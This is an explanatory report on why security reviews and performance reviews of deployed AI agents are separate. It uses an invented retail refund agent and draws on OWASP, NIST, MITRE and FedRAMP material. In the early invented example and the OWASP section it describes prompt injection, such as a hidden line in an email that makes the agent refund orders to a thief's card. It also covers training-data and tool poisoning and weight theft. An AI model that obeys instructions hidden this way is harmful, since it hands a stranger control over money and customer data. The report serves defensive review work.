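# Security review and performance review of AI systems before deployment: why passing one does not establish the other

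## What are the two reviews, and why are there two?

Before deploying an AI system, an organisation usually needs to find out two separate things. A security review assesses how well the system and its data hold up against unauthorised and hostile action. A performance review assesses whether the system does its job well enough, and reliably enough, in its intended use. The two reviews grew out of different engineering traditions, and a system can pass either one while failing the other.

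In an invented example, a retailer builds a program that reads customers' emails, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and issues a refund if the policy allows one. The retailer has two candidate versions of the program.

Version A handles ordinary requests almost perfectly, but it follows instructions that a stranger hides in an email. Someone writes to ask about a late parcel and adds, in white text on a white background, a line telling the program to refund the last five orders to a new card. Version A issues the refunds. Security specialists call this prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system follows them.

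Version B ignores the hidden line. Testers also try other hiding places, other languages and notes forged to look like they came from the retailer's staff, and B resists every attack. But it misapplies the refund policy in 4% of ordinary requests. For example, it sometimes counts the 30-day return window from the day of the order instead of the day of delivery, and so refuses refunds to customers whose parcels came late. At 500 requests a day, 20 customers a day get a wrong decision without any attack.

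If the retailer accepts errors in at most 1% of ordinary requests, Version A passes the performance review but fails the security review, and Version B does the reverse. A retailer that ran only one review would ship a version with a serious defect that the other review would have caught.

### System, agent, performance, reliability

In the rest of this report, an AI system is a model (the trained network that turns input into output) together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people around it. The refund program is also an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. Both reviews have to cover the whole system. The hidden line makes Version A lose money only because the model has access to the payment tool. Without that access, the line would produce an odd reply at worst. The rest of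 the system also matters for errors that involve no attacker. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that accurate responses alone cannot establish the reliability of a workflow that also involves retrieval, tools or human review.

Performance is how well the system does its job, measured in whatever way suits the job, such as the share of correct decisions or the time a customer waits. Reliability is a narrower measure, the probability that the system does what its users require, without failure, over a stated period or number of uses under stated conditions. Version B decides 96% of ordinary requests correctly. If errors are independent, its reliability is about 44% over 20 requests (0.96^20) and under 2% over 100.

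The "stated conditions" matter in that definition. Zhao argues that two people running the same program can face different probabilities of failure, because one often sends the inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does. A system's operational profile is the mix of requests and conditions it will meet in real use, including how often each occurs. Version B's 4% applies to one such mix. In December, when more parcels arrive late, the same software with the same fault would get more decisions wrong.

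### A shared vocabulary

The terms for both reviews have a common source in computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), tried to write down a minimum consensus among specialists who had been using different words for related problems. Their broadest term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. They break dependability and security down into attributes, which look like this for the refund agent:

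- *Confidentiality* is the absence of unauthorised disclosure. The agent lacks it if it tells one customer what another has bought.
- *Integrity* is the absence of improper alterations to the system, its payment records included.
- *Availability* is readiness for correct service. An agent that is down all morning lacks it.
- *Reliability* is continuity of correct service. This is Version B's weak point.
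- *Safety* is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- *Maintainability* is the ability to undergo repairs and changes.

Security, in this scheme, combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. Reliability belongs only to dependability, but integrity and availability belong to both. The two uses differ in whether they concern authorisation. For security purposes, Avižienis and colleagues read "improper" as "unauthorised", and their single-phrase definition of security is "the absence of unauthorized access to, or handling of, system state."

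This explains exactly how the two versions differ. The retailer's ledger could show both errors as money the retailer should not have paid, sent by an agent with permission to pay it. Version B makes a bad decision within its authority when it refunds a customer who doesn't qualify. When Version A pays out because of the hidden line, a stranger with no authority to order refunds has made the decision and used the agent's authority to carry it out.

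Avižienis and colleagues also describe how things go wrong, in a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when the service departs from what it should be. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it. Version B misreads the return window, which is an internal fault that ordinary requests activate several times a day. Version A also has an internal fault, because it can treat text in a customer's email as an instruction, but ordinary customers don't write emails that would activate it. Avižienis and colleagues call an internal fault that lets an external one do harm a vulnerability. Nobody planted the one in Version A, and they say the flaw behind an exploit is typically an ordinary development mistake, while the malice comes from outside with the attack.

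Both versions contain unintentional engineering mistakes, but different conditions trigger them. A tester who replays last month's real mail will quickly find B's mistake and will probably never see A's.

Safety needs to be treated separately, because people often use the word loosely for either review. Zhao defines it as freedom from intolerable harm. Most of Version B's errors make it unreliable but not unsafe. For example, wrongly refusing a refund of 30 pounds annoys the customer, but a phone call can fix it. Disclosing a customer's new address to a violent former partner would be a safety failure, and it could result from a hidden instruction or an ordinary mix-up between two accounts. Harm can therefore result from a security breach or from poor reliability, and a system can also make frequent mistakes that hurt no one. For that reason, Zhao treats a reliability claim as a complement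 to separate arguments about safety and security, which need their own analyses of hazards and threats.

### Why the work was divided

There are two reviews partly for historical reasons. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the dependability and security communities developed separately and later converged. Dependability specialists concentrated on unintentional faults, then came to see that these were only part of the problem. Security specialists focused mostly on confidentiality and later gave more weight to integrity and availability. If this history were the only reason for the division, one merged review might be enough.

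A better reason for having two reviews is that security work assumes an opponent. Brookings' *What do we mean by security anyway* defines a malfunction as any departure from a machine's expected behaviour, and counts it as a security problem when an adversary causes it, rather than error or accident.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a guide by Google engineers (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), draws the same contrast for conventional software. Its chapter *Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins and Huska, compares two incidents. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, noticed a small accounting error and spent ten months tracking the person behind it, who was stealing US government secrets. In 2012 a Google data centre in Belgium lost power and some data was corrupted because a cat had damaged a nearby power supply. Adkins and Huska count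 hardware faults, surges of user interest and stray fishing vessels among the "adversaries" of reliability, which cause harm unintentionally, while the adversaries of security are people who deliberately try to harm the system.

When failures come from ordinary use, rare combinations of events stay rare, and a tester can reasonably spend less time on them. Columbia University's *Security is Hard*, a set of lecture notes, warns that this assumption fails in security because "your adversary is creating improbabilities." The attacker looks for the one strange input that breaks the system and then sends it on purpose, as often as it is useful. Wildpaner, drawing on a side career in breaking into networks, writes in *Foreword by Michael Wildpaner* that defenders have to protect against every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one weakness.

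Ordinary use can still bring a system down without an attack. Adkins and colleagues describe a password manager that Google built for a small group of its system administrators, which had run for five years without an outage. In September 2012, the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the staff buses had changed. So many people looked it up that they overwhelmed the main copy of the service and then the backup. The tool was built to guard secrets, and it failed under requests from people who were authorised to make them. Its five years without an outage were evidence about a different operational profile, that of use by a small group of administrators.

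What counts as good enough also depends on whether there is an opponent. Avižienis and colleagues say that a specification must give the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for named classes of faults and a given environment of use. For honest requests to the refund agent, the retailer can set these limits at, say, 1% wrong decisions, with none costing more than a fixed sum. For hostile emails, an acceptable frequency is hard to specify because the thief chooses how often to write. Security reviewers therefore tend to work from a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, and what access and resources they have. They then judge whether such a person could succeed and how much effort and money it would take. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues conceded that there was no consensus on how to measure dependability and security, and they listed unified measures as future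 work. Without a common unit, reviewers cannot simply add the two scores and let a good one offset a bad one.

The two kinds of specialist can want opposite things from the same component. An electronic door lock that opens when the power fails lets people out of a burning building, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power. Similarly, if the refund agent's policy database goes down, the agent could approve small refunds anyway, so that customers aren't left waiting, or hold all requests until the database returns. A reliability engineer has good reasons to prefer the first option, but a security engineer will ask who might take the database down to get refunds they aren't owed.

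In *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues describe the corresponding division of labour in software teams. Developers build the core functions. A security engineer looks at the product as an attacker would, and a reliability engineer traces what the product depends on and works out which measurements will show whether customers are getting the service they were promised. Security and reliability require different skills, and few people have both in depth.

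### Is the division a mistake?

The main objection appears in Google's own book. Google's *Preface* opens with the question of whether a system can be truly reliable if it isn't fundamentally secure, or secure if it is unreliable, and goes on to challenge the dividing lines between professional roles. On this view, Version A was never reliable, since anyone with an email account can make it misbehave. Some writers use "security" just as broadly. O'Reilly's *What Is Security Engineering?* defines the field as building systems that remain dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance," which would make both versions of the refund agent the security engineer's responsibility.

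Some of this is a disagreement about words. If "reliable" means dependable against everything, an insecure system isn't reliable. If it means dependable under stated conditions, Version A is reliable for honest mail, and that claim doesn't cover any other kind. The narrower usage seems better for a deployment decision because somebody then has to write the conditions down.

The rest of the objection is about organisation, and it is fair. Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues warn that the same failures will recur if a company hands security and reliability to an isolated team that cannot make others change anything. They also point out that Google could make itself nearly 100% safe from malicious actors by switching off its data centres and computers, but it would then have no customers. Similarly, a refund agent that refused every email would resist hidden instructions but handle no refunds. These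 are good reasons for specialists to work together from the start of a project, but not for treating a test of one property as a test of the other. People who assess AI systems have kept the two separate. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists what public commenters said AI evaluations should cover, and it lists security separately from checks on claims about accuracy, robustness and fitness for purpose.

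There is less agreement about who should make decisions based on each review. Hansen (2020), in *Introducing our new book “Building Secure and Reliable Systems”*, recalls seeing organisations of all sizes struggle over whether security should be centralised or federated, independent or embedded. Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues have seen heads of security report to almost every kind of senior executive, and they call no arrangement right or wrong. Google gave its central security team a reporting line separate from the product teams so that it could raise problems without the conflicts of interest that other leaders may have. In its more complex product teams, a director or vice-president makes the difficult decisions about whether to launch or fix problems first. The last row of the table therefore shows only a common pattern.

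| | Security review | Performance review |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can someone without authority make the system act, reveal information or stop working? | Does the system do its intended job well enough, and reliably enough, in its intended use? |
| Source of test cases | The threat model, and testers who play the attacker | The operational profile: real or realistic requests in the proportions expected in use |
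| Evidence produced | Attacks that succeeded or failed, with the access and effort each took | Failure rates with their uncertainty, sorted by type and severity |
| Usual decision-maker | The head of security, or a senior executive who accepts the remaining risk | The product or business owner who answers for the service |

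## What does a security review examine?

A security review starts by defining what is under review and ends with a list of risks that someone has to accept or refuse. Organisations differ on the steps in between, but two published procedures cover most of them. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization SAR Debrief Guidance* (2022), from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets out what independent assessors should present to the agency that will decide whether to accept the risks. Smith's *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research laboratory, describes a seven-step assessment for systems that contain AI. The invented refund agent can go through the same steps.

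### Boundary, assets and threat model

The reviewers first decide what the review will cover. For the refund agent, that includes the model, the program that calls it, the order database, the policy document and the payment tool. It is easier to forget the retailer's mail server, which determines what the agent reads, and the debugging log, which may hold copies of customers' emails. If an outside company hosts the model, every email leaves the retailer's network.

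FedRAMP has assessors check the boundary themselves, including whether it omits any component the service needs to run or stay secure. For certain outside services they did not test, assessors describe the data each one receives and what could happen if someone compromised it. The official who decides whether to approve the service can then see which untested risks come with approval. For AI, Smith adds the step of finding out whether the system has a machine-learning component and, if so, where it is.

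The reviewers next list the system's assets, which are the things an attacker might want to take, change or block. These include the retailer's money, the names, addresses and order histories the agent can read, and the password it holds for the payment tool. The policy document is also an asset, because anyone who can edit it can change who gets a refund. In Smith's approach, specialists go through possible scenarios with the system's owners, who rate each concern by its consequences. At the end of the assessment, the specialists match the flaws they found to those ratings.

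The threat model then states who might attack these assets, and with what access. A short one for the refund agent could look like this:

| Attacker | Aim | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | One refund that the customer isn't owed | Can email the agent about a real order |
| Organised thief | Many refunds, paid to the thief's own cards | Many email addresses and time to try variations |
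| Intruder at a supplier | Customer data, or lasting control of the agent | Can alter a model or tool that the retailer installs |
| Former employee | Money or revenge | Knows the refund policy and may still have a working password |

The access column largely determines what the reviewers test. A thief who can only send email cannot alter the model's training data, so the reviewers don't need to test that attack. If the retailer later decides to train the model further on old customer emails, the same thief could alter the training data by sending emails, and the threat model needs rewriting even though the attackers haven't changed.

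### Checking the safeguards

The reviewers now check the safeguards that the system is supposed to have. Many organisations take their list from a standard catalogue, such as the widely used SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls each safeguard a control. In a draft outline on applying the catalogue to AI, NIST (2026) suggests that organisations consider giving each automated service its own identity. If the refund agent shared a payment account with the customer-service team, nobody could tell from the ledger which of them had made a given payment.

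The outline also applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs for its job. The refund agent needs to look up one customer's order and return money to the card that paid for it, but it doesn't need to be able to pay a new card. If the retailer removes that ability, the hidden line that defeats Version A can still trigger refunds, but the money goes to the customers who placed the orders instead of the thief.

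For encryption, FedRAMP's assessors classify every place where the system stores or sends data as unencrypted, encrypted with unapproved methods, or encrypted with approved ones. For logging, the reviewers of the refund agent would check that the retailer can trace each refund to the email that led to it, and that someone receives an alert when refunds suddenly double.

Patching means installing fixes for known flaws. When a supplier hasn't yet released a fix, FedRAMP expects the operator to check with the supplier at least once a month. If the flaw is high risk, the operator has 30 days to reduce the risk to moderate by other means.

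Automated scanners look for known weaknesses that patching has missed. In its outline, NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or the software around it, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It also warns that ordinary scanning may need some adapting for machine-learning systems, because they rely on specialised libraries that change frequently.

### Attacking the system

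In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system within an agreed scope. Red teaming is the wider practice of having people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system fail. Testers of the refund agent would send it emails with hidden instructions, ask it for other customers' details, and try to reach the payment password through a neighbouring system.

Smith divides this part of the work into three assessments. One team looks for ways to subvert the model itself. Another tries to reach it through the supporting infrastructure, such as a configuration file that too many people can read. A third measures how well the model performs. When testers exploit a flaw, they record how easy, stealthy and damaging the attack was. They also list what they did not evaluate, so that a reader doesn't assume an unmentioned component, such as the mail server, was tested and found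 secure. FedRAMP similarly asks penetration testers to explain why any standard line of attack did not apply.

A control assessment checks whether the required safeguards are present and working, while an adversarial test shows whether testers can cause harm despite them. In Smith's words, a cyber assessment looks for vulnerabilities "even if specifications and requirements are met."

Version A shows why both are necessary. It could pass a control assessment with its own identity, approved encryption, full logs and up-to-date software. When the stranger's hidden line arrives, all these safeguards work, but the refunds still go out, over an encrypted connection from an authorised account, and the log records every one. A tester who sends a few emails with hidden instructions would soon find the problem.

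Attack testing can also miss problems that a control assessment would catch. Suppose that testers spend two weeks attacking Version B without success, but someone has switched off its logging. The attacks may never reveal this, because none of them depended on the logs, and the retailer would find out only when it had a real theft to investigate. A control assessment would catch the missing logs because it checks every control on a list. But it is limited to what is on that list, and a checklist written before language models could read email won't include a check for hidden instructions.

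The quality of a control assessment also depends on how well the assessor checks the safeguards. FedRAMP reminds assessors that they must describe how they independently validated a safeguard, not just repeat the operator's description of it.

### Findings and residual risk

Everything the reviewers find goes into a register. Under FedRAMP's guidance, any control that falls short becomes an open risk unless the operator corrected it during testing. For high and moderate risks that remain open, the operator gives a plan and a completion date. The operator may also argue that a finding was a false positive, or that another safeguard makes it less serious than first rated, but the agency has to approve the change.

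FedRAMP has a separate category, the operational requirement, for a weakness that the operator cannot correct without affecting how the system works. Such a weakness stays on the register as an open risk, needs the agency's approval, and is reassessed periodically. The category was designed for conventional cloud services, but it fits the refund agent rather well. The agent's job is to read emails from strangers, so the retailer can't remove its exposure to hidden instructions and keep the product. The retailer can limit the losses from a successful attack, for example by capping refunds or sending large ones to a person.

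The risk that remains after the fixes is called residual risk. The reviewers describe it, and someone with the authority decides whether to accept it. In the US government, acceptance takes the form of an authorization to operate.

### What an AI model adds

Most of these steps would also be part of reviewing ordinary software, such as a payroll system. The model brings additional risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the risks of applications that use large language models (LLMs) in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The latest edition draws on hundreds of contributors and thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026).

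Prompt injection is at the top of the list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP uses the term for any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, including text that users type themselves.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text. Conventional software had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms and some programs ran them. Programmers learned to keep the command separate from whatever the user typed. NIST's outline recommends similar checks on a model's inputs to catch system commands. That should help with commands in a fixed syntax, but a sentence asking for a refund to a new card has no fixed form and can look a lot like one an honest customer would write.

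The instructions can also be hidden in images, audio or video. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list, notes that the 2026 edition covers these cases, along with injections that are stored in an agent's permanent memory. Stored injections affect every later session that reads from that memory, so a reviewer who tests each email with a fresh copy of the agent would miss them.

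A model can leak private data by repeating confidential material from its training data or from another customer's file that the software has given it. Attackers can also extract the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools, which makes later attacks easier to target. According to Invicti, OWASP advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover these instructions and descriptions, and to keep secrets out of them.

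In a poisoning attack, someone who can influence the training data plants examples that change what the model learns. The effects may appear only under conditions the attacker chose. A retailer that buys a finished model can't inspect every example it was trained on, so its reviewers have to ask where the model and its data came from and who could have changed them along the way.

Tools need the same scrutiny. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, distinguishes two threats from tools. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes a harmful tool that someone connects to an agent, while *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tampering with a harmless tool that the agent already uses. A check at installation could catch a harmful new tool, but it would miss a change to the refund agent's order-lookup tool six months later.

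An attacker may also want the model itself. Its weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker can copy the file of weights, or send the system enough questions to train an imitation on its answers. Limiting the number of requests from each source makes imitation harder, and also protects the owner from an attacker who wants to run up the bill. If the retailer rents its model, protecting the weights is mostly the supplier's responsibility, and the retailer's reviewers would ask for evidence that the supplier does so.

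The last addition is excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third place on OWASP's list in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The remedy is to reduce all three. A reviewer can check this without attacking the system, by listing the agent's tools and asking what would break without each one.

### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE ask of a reviewer

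The three organisations offer different kinds of help, and their work is at different stages. NIST is developing a set of voluntary overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular kinds of AI system. The overlays are unfinished. NIST plans to cover five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and model developers.

So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an outline of the overlay, in January 2026. The outline covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures or screens job applicants. It gives eleven controls as worked examples and lists several dozen more candidates. It is written for organisations that already have NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, so an organisation without them can't start with the overlay.

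NIST planned to issue the first full drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still had nothing newer than the January outline. The project had been renamed because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST plans to issue the volume on agents last and expects to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, anyone reviewing a refund agent for a US agency has to adapt the general catalogue themselves.

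OWASP's list is finished and much shorter. A reviewer goes through ten risks and checks for the recommended defences against each. The order of the risks is less solid than the numbering suggests. Invicti reports that a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which OWASP could classify 6,639. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone.

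OWASP attributes the small number of clean prompt injection cases in public databases to security teams' strong defenses against it. That may well be right, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few people attempted the attack. The refund agent's reviewers should test for prompt injection regardless of where it ranks in national or global incident counts, because the agent reads strangers' emails all day and can pay out money.

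Reviewers of agents also need a second document, the separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications that OWASP published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list says that neither list covers the full picture alone. The newer LLM list mainly advises building the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model, and limiting what the model can then do.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues how attackers behave, following the pattern of MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker pursues, from reconnaissance and first access to stealing data and doing damage. Each tactic includes techniques, with labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized" to show their maturity. A reviewer can use ATLAS to fill out a threat model by taking the organised thief through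 the tactics in turn and asking what the thief could do and what would stop it.

ATLAS changes quickly, so a threat model written from last year's edition will have gaps. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS moved to monthly releases and that one collaboration with companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The same project has begun to turn the catalogue into tests that reviewers can run, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots.

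The ATLAS catalogue is also useful after something has gone wrong. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, it mapped attack patterns onto ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers relied on. A safeguard at a chokepoint can stop several attacks, which is a good reason to prioritize it over a safeguard that stops only one.

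### Testing what a model could do to others

Some of the best-known AI security tests measure what a model could help an attacker do to other people, such as find weaknesses in someone else's network, whereas the retailer's security review examines dangers to the retailer's own system. Bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, often run these tests before a developer releases a new model. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* cites a CAISI draft on this kind of misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as a resource for AI developers.

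A test of how much a model could help a hacker does not show how easily an outsider could misuse the model. The model inside Version A might be useless to a hacker and still obey the hidden line. A model that is very good at breaking into networks might be hard for an outsider to misuse if it runs in a sealed environment, with no tools and only trusted staff as users. So if a supplier tells the retailer that a government body has tested its model, the retailer should ask what the testers measured.

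Misuse data records what people have done with AI, but it can resemble a security review because the two share a vocabulary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mapped the activity of accounts that its safeguards and investigators identified onto ATT&CK, and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. These figures could help the retailer write a realistic threat model, since its attackers may also have AI tools, but they can't show whether its refund agent will follow a stranger's instructions.

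The two questions are still connected, because the more harm a model could help people do, the stronger the security its developer needs to keep the weights from being stolen.

### What the review leaves out

NIST's overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. FedRAMP's guidance for assessors covers boundaries, encryption, attacks and open risks, but not measuring how often the service gives a correct result. A security review therefore does not establish whether the system's ordinary answers are correct.

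Security documents mention accuracy in places. NIST's outline warns that a small configuration change can make a predictive model less accurate. It also says that organisations shouldn't deploy a model that misses their own quality metrics, though it presents those metrics mainly as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks. OWASP goes further and ranks misinformation seventh among its risks. Invicti reports that practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom but that it ranked near the top in the incident data, so wrong answers seem to cause more trouble than security specialists expected. OWASP's remedies are to base outputs on authoritative sources and to have the model verify claims before it acts. A reviewer can confirm that both measures are in place without learning how many refunds the agent gets wrong.

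Smith's procedure does measure the model's performance, but in a separate third assessment, with machine-learning specialists on the team. Without that assessment, Version B would get an excellent report, because nobody has tampered with its policy document, no outsider can give it orders, and its logs record every decision, including the wrong ones.

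## What does a performance review examine?

A performance review checks a sample of the system's decisions against the correct answers to estimate how often the system will fail in use and how uncertain that estimate is. Most of the method comes from software reliability engineering, a field decades older than language models.

### Stating the claim

The reviewers first write down what they are trying to establish. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

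Zhao uses the example of an invented customer-support model that answers billing questions but can't change accounts. The company will accept a version of the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure. Each dispute is a whole conversation, which may end when the model answers the question, the model hands the customer over to a person, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches its turn limit. The reviewers have to decide beforehand which of these endings count as success.

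A performance review of the refund agent could test the claim that this version, with this policy document and payment tool, wrongly decides fewer than 1% of the refund requests in the retailer's ordinary email. A request here includes everything the agent does from opening the email to closing the case.

### Defining failure

Reviewers sort failures by severity and set a limit for each class, since the retailer would not want to count a clumsy sentence in a reply together with a leaked address. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses two invented file-management agents to show that equally accurate systems may not be interchangeable. Each agent completes 80% of its tasks, but one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

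An agent can also get the right result in an unacceptable way. In another example from Pan and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller happens to be the account holder, so no harm follows, but they would still record a failure. They would record a success when an agent hands a case to a person because it can't support a conclusion. That seems right, but an agent that handed over every case would then never fail, so the retailer should also limit handovers.

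Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to find failures worth testing for. They write down how each part of the system could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit the damage. For example, the refund agent's payment tool might time out after sending the money, so the agent tries again and the customer gets two refunds. Two payments against one order would reveal the problem, and a payment tool that blocks the second payment would prevent it. Pan and colleagues recommend examining the agent's cycle of acting and checking, its use of its authority, and its interactions with other agents, as well as the model.

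### Describing the operational profile

The reviewers next estimate how often each kind of request will occur. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on the next request it receives. In the simplified form that Zhao uses, it is a weighted sum:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x), summed over every possible request x

P(x) is the probability, taken from the operational profile, that the next request is x. F(x) is 1 if the system fails on that request and 0 if it doesn't. For a system that may respond differently to the same request, F(x) can be the probability that it fails on x.

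In practice, reviewers group similar requests. With invented figures for Version B, the sum could look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Wrong decisions | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Damaged or wrong item | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Return after a late delivery | 10% | 27% | 2.7% |
| All requests | 100% | | 4.0% |

If late deliveries rise to 25% of requests in December and ordinary returns fall to 55%, the failure rate almost doubles, to 7.9%.

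The retailer can take most of the shares from last year's mail. Zhao warns that such records are incomplete, because some important groups of customers appear rarely and privacy rules limit what a company may keep. Customers may also write differently once they know a program will read their emails. Where the shares are uncertain, the reviewers can repeat the calculation with several plausible mixes and see whether the system still meets its limit.

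### Choosing the test cases

Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will behave in use. Debug testers should try strange and difficult requests, while acceptance testers should draw requests in the proportions in which customers will send them, even if most are routine.

The number of faults that testers find is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

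Testers can still give extra attention to the rare requests that worry them most. For example, they could make late deliveries half of the sample, then reduce their weight to 10% when calculating the overall rate. This works only if they know how they chose the cases, and no weighting can make up for a kind of request they left out.

The sample also needs to include the different ways customers write the same request. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show how often real users would choose a format that causes trouble. Real emails are useful because they vary naturally in spelling, layout and tone.

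### Judging the outcomes

Somebody or something then has to decide whether each result was a failure. Reliability engineers call this decision procedure the oracle. Many testers use a program or another language model because human judges are expensive and sometimes disagree.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence that these judges are often poor or untested. Because judges can agree by chance, statisticians use coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In a preprint by Gurram that Caban cites, agreement between two people was 0.835. Agreement between either person and a program that looked for expected words in the answer was only 0.049. The figure was 0.567 for a single language model and 0.432 for a panel of three, so adding judges did not bring the result closer to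 human judgment.

The correction for chance matters most when failures are rare. A judge that approved every decision Version B made would agree with an expert 96% of the time and find none of the errors. Of the 55 papers on AI evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose papers to cover different kinds of failing, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. The survey also estimates that about 80% of the papers used such statistics wrongly, incompletely or not at all. That estimate is even less certain, because ratings by Caban and three language models gave figures ranging from 61% to 84%.

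A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. Caban gives the example of a checker that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It would pass an answer stating that Paris is not the capital. The refund agent's reviewers could make a similar mistake by writing a checker that counts the 30-day return window from the day of the order. Version B misreads the policy in the same way, so the checker would approve all of those errors.

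Zhao suggests having experts check part of the sample, using their decisions to estimate how often the automatic judge errs, and including that error in the final uncertainty. For the refund agent, the experts should check some cases that the automatic judge passed, because otherwise they won't find the failures it missed.

### Repeating the trials

A language model may handle the same request differently the second time. Reviewers can estimate its overall failure rate by running enough separate requests once each. Running each request several times shows whether failures are confined to particular requests or could happen on any of them.

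Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. They score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts, or fails in all five, scores 1, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one that has a 60% chance on every task. A retailer using the first agent could send the known difficult cases to its staff, whereas staff would have to check everything the second agent did.

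### Reporting the failure rate

Suppose that Version A handles 3,000 representative requests and the reviewers find no wrong refund. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails on a proportion p of requests, the probability of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The reviewers find the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0998%

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because at any higher rate, this many tests without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

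Version A is well within the retailer's 1% limit. Testing 299 requests without a failure would have been enough to meet it. But at 500 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean a wrong refund about every other day. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would have raised the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

Reviewers should compare the limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, not with the estimated rate. In Zhao's billing example, the estimated rate of serious failure is 1.8%, below the 2.5% limit, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the system on that evidence. The true rate may still be within the limit, and a larger sample might show whether it is.

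The calculation for Version A depends on four assumptions:

- *The cases are independent.* If the sample really consists of 300 emails, each in ten wordings that always succeed or fail together, the reviewers have only 300 useful tests. The upper bound rises to 1%.
- *The mix is representative.* A sample from June may contain too few late deliveries to support a claim about December.
- *The judge is accurate.* If the checker misses half of all wrong refunds, the same clean result supports an upper bound of only about 0.2%.
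- *The system stays the same.* Zhao includes the instructions, document retrieval, filters and routing in the tested version, along with the model's weights. A supplier might change a rented model without the retailer doing anything, so the retailer needs to know which changes call for a new test.

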